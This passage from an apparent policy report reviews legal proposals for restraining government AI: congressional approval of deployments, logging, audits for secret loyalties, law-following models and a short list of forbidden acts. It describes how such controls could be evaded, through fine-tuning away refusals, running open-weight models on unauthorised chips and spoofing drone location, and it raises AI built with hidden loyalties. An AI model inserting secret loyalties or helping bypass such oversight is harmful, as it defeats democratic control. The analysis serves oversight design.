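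The paper also leaves open whether such a law would unconstitutionally interfere with the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. The answer largely determines whether the proposal works against a hostile executive. If agents must accept the Justice Department's interpretations, a memo from the department can remove any restraint. If they follow the courts instead, one district judge might change the behaviour of every agent in the government. The paper suggests that a panel of judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear these disputes first.

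### Advice and consent for AI systems

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) concedes that under his earlier proposal, an agent that obeys every law can still help a leader exploit a gap in the law. He adds that Congress cannot foresee all the choices in building a government AI system but could judge a particular system put before it. The Senate already confirms department heads, and he argues that if a few AI systems could do nearly all of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of its head.

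The procedure would have five steps:

1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", areas of government where AI poses the greatest danger to liberty. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country.
2. Congress bans AI from those areas unless a statute expressly allows it. The same law approves some uses in advance, including testing and perhaps "narrow" AI that does one limited task.
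3. An agency develops and tests a system with generous funding, and briefs the relevant committees as it goes.
4. The president sends Congress a proposal that describes the system, its safeguards and test results, who may use it and for what, and which later changes would be allowed.
5. Congress negotiates, amends the proposal and passes an ordinary law approving it. The law could set an expiry date, or cancel the approval if the agency breaks a condition.

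Officials and suppliers who willfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties. A new congressional office, with separate majority and minority staff, would examine the proposals.

O'Keefe gives the example of a system that combines purchased data, camera footage and mortgage applications to find possible crimes and recommend prosecutions. It might find thousands of genuine offences, but a malicious government could aim it only at its opponents. That abuse would be hard to define in a general statute, but before approving such a system, Congress could ask how it chooses its targets.

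The main strength of O'Keefe's design is that the limit stays in place if Congress does nothing. Since *Chadha*, Congress has needed a new law to take back a power it has given the president. Under this design, the president would need a new law to exceed the limit, and an approval passed as ordinary legislation would satisfy *Chadha*.

O'Keefe compares the ban to the Posse Comitatus Act, which bars federal troops from enforcing the law at home unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The Insurrection Act gives presidents a broad standing exception to that rule, and one loosely worded approval could create a similar exception to an AI ban. Approving narrow AI in advance is also risky, because a program that only ranks taxpayers for audits might count as narrow, and tax audits are not among his suggested areas anyway.

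O'Keefe accepts that giving a gridlocked Congress more technical work may seem unwise. He replies that automating the executive without closer oversight would be disastrous, and that early Congresses set the exact number of troops and even their daily rations. But soldiers' rations change much less often than AI models. If Congress had to approve every new version, agencies would be using outdated models, and if it approved whole families of models, it would know much less about what it was approving. A Senate minority could also use the 60-vote rule to block a useful system.

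### How the proposals compare

The ratings below are this report's judgements, not the researchers'. The enactment ratings are for the Congress that meets in January 2027, assuming Trump is still in office.

| Proposal | Enactment | Survival | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs as federal records | Fair: extends the existing AI inventories, but intelligence agencies would object | Fair: repeal needs a new law, but agencies can interpret exemptions broadly | Poor: depends on the archivist and attorney general unless a copy goes elsewhere |
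| Automatic notice to an oversight body | Poor: presidents would claim privilege | Fair: the executive runs the software and could weaken it | Fair: overseers would notice if the notices stopped, but not if someone filtered them |
| Limits on one person's force, with several approvals | Fair inside the country, poor in war: commanders fear delay | Good if engineers build it into the machines, poor if it is only a rule | Fair: a judge can refuse approval, but needs others to obey |
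| Audits for secret loyalties | Fair: companies have already accepted outside audits in principle | Fair: contracts last for years, but agencies can choose other suppliers | Fair: works on companies, less well on a secret government model |
| Law-following AI in government | Fair: opposing it looks bad, but a president may see a threat to his control | Poor: a government could retrain the model or reinterpret the law | Fair: an outside tester could check it before use, but not continuously |
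| Advice and consent | Poor: a president would have to give up a power he already has | Good: deadlock keeps the ban, though a friendly majority could approve anything | Fair: anyone can check whether an approval exists, but secret use is hard to detect |
| Distributed design for a national AI project | Good if Congress includes it in the law that funds the project, poor afterwards | Fair: several partners would resist a takeover | Fair: partners can withhold cooperation, but secrecy limits what they know |

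### Whether a model can recognise an attack on the constitution

Forethought suggests a smaller duty than law-following AI would impose: government systems would have to refuse to help undermine the constitutional order. This could cover some of the lawful steps leaders take to dismantle democracy. Forethought acknowledges that compliance would be hard to assess and that developers would have to avoid making models that refuse too much. Davidson and colleagues add that it is unclear how a model should interpret the law when rival parties make contradictory claims.

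Any version of the duty would have required a model to refuse to help keep South Korean legislators out of their chamber in 2024. Turkey's 2010 changes to its Constitutional Court are a harder case because voters approved them in a referendum. Refusing to help draft them would have obstructed a democratic decision, but agreeing would have helped the government gain influence over the court. Under a general standard, whoever wrote the model's training examples would in effect settle such disputes.

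A short list of acts forbidden to AI systems is more practical. It could include stopping a legislature from meeting, detaining its members without a court order, altering a vote count, and building a secret loyalty into another AI system. Davidson and colleagues note that the last of these may not be illegal now. The list would stop few cases of executive aggrandizement, but developers could train models to follow it and auditors could test whether they do.

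A list does not settle what military AI should do when two people claim to be the lawful president. *AI 2027*, a scenario that O'Keefe and colleagues cite, suggests that military AI could leave the crisis to human troops. This is sensible if many human troops remain, but with few left, a plotter may need only a small loyal force to seize power. Davidson raises this objection to neutral armies.

### Retraining or replacing a compliant model

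A government that holds a copy of a model could remove its refusals by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples). Davidson and colleagues warn that any fine-tuning might produce a model that violates its original rules, and technical staff at AI companies routinely fine-tune models. A test before deployment is therefore weak evidence of how the model an agency is using six months later will behave.

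The law could require a new test after every significant change, and require the approved model's fingerprint to be stored with a court or the GAO so that inspectors could compare it with the model in use. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that Congress could require the government to run AI agents only on chips that reject uncertified agents. A determined president could evade all these measures by secretly buying other chips and running a free open-weight model on them.

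Evading the safeguards would still require engineers, who might refuse, unless AI did the engineering. Davidson and colleagues therefore want AI systems that help build other AI systems to refuse any request to bypass security or insert a secret loyalty. This may be the most important prohibition, because the other safeguards depend on it.

### The cost to military speed

Forethought takes this objection seriously, writing that "protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition", and favours safeguards that reduce capability only slightly. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly argue against a complete ban on AI agents in government, because foreign rivals might adopt them without hesitation and officials may need trusted AI to supervise other AI.

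The proposals differ greatly in how much they would hinder the military. Logging does not delay operations, and audits happen before a weapon reaches the field. Requiring several approvals for each shot could be dangerous, but requiring them once, when commanders start an operation, would be much less so. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter also raise the possibility of an enemy exploiting a fixed constraint. If drones never fired near hospitals, for example, enemy troops would gather there.

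Geofencing could limit the strictest rules to the home country, where speed matters least. But machines often determine their location from satellite signals, which can be faked. An enemy could make a drone abroad follow the domestic rules, and a plotter could make a drone at home follow the looser foreign ones. Engineers would need to combine several ways of establishing location. Commanders would also need an exception for a real invasion, but a hostile president might falsely claim that one was under way.

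### Whose allies become the overseers

Each of these laws must specify who writes the tests, reads the logs and grants the approvals, so the majority that passes it could appoint its allies to these roles. Proposals for law-following AI are especially vulnerable because a partisan tester could fail every model that carried out lawful policies the tester disliked.

The congressional office O'Keefe proposes would give each party its own experts to try to prevent biased approval decisions. The majority would get more money, but the minority would have protected funding and could publish its own analysis of a system. The majority would still decide whether to approve the system, so the minority could expose a biased decision but not block it.

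Automatic notice carries a different risk, because a committee with a live feed from the FBI's AI systems could learn of investigations into its own members or their donors and warn them. To reduce that risk, the notices could contain only enough information to identify a suspicious request and preserve the records, and a judge could decide whether the committee sees more.

Democrats will chair every committee in both chambers from January 2027, so Republicans would have good reason to reject a bill that sent notices only to the chairs. Democrats would give up very little if the notices went to the senior member of each party at the same time, and they would want the same access once they were back in the minority.
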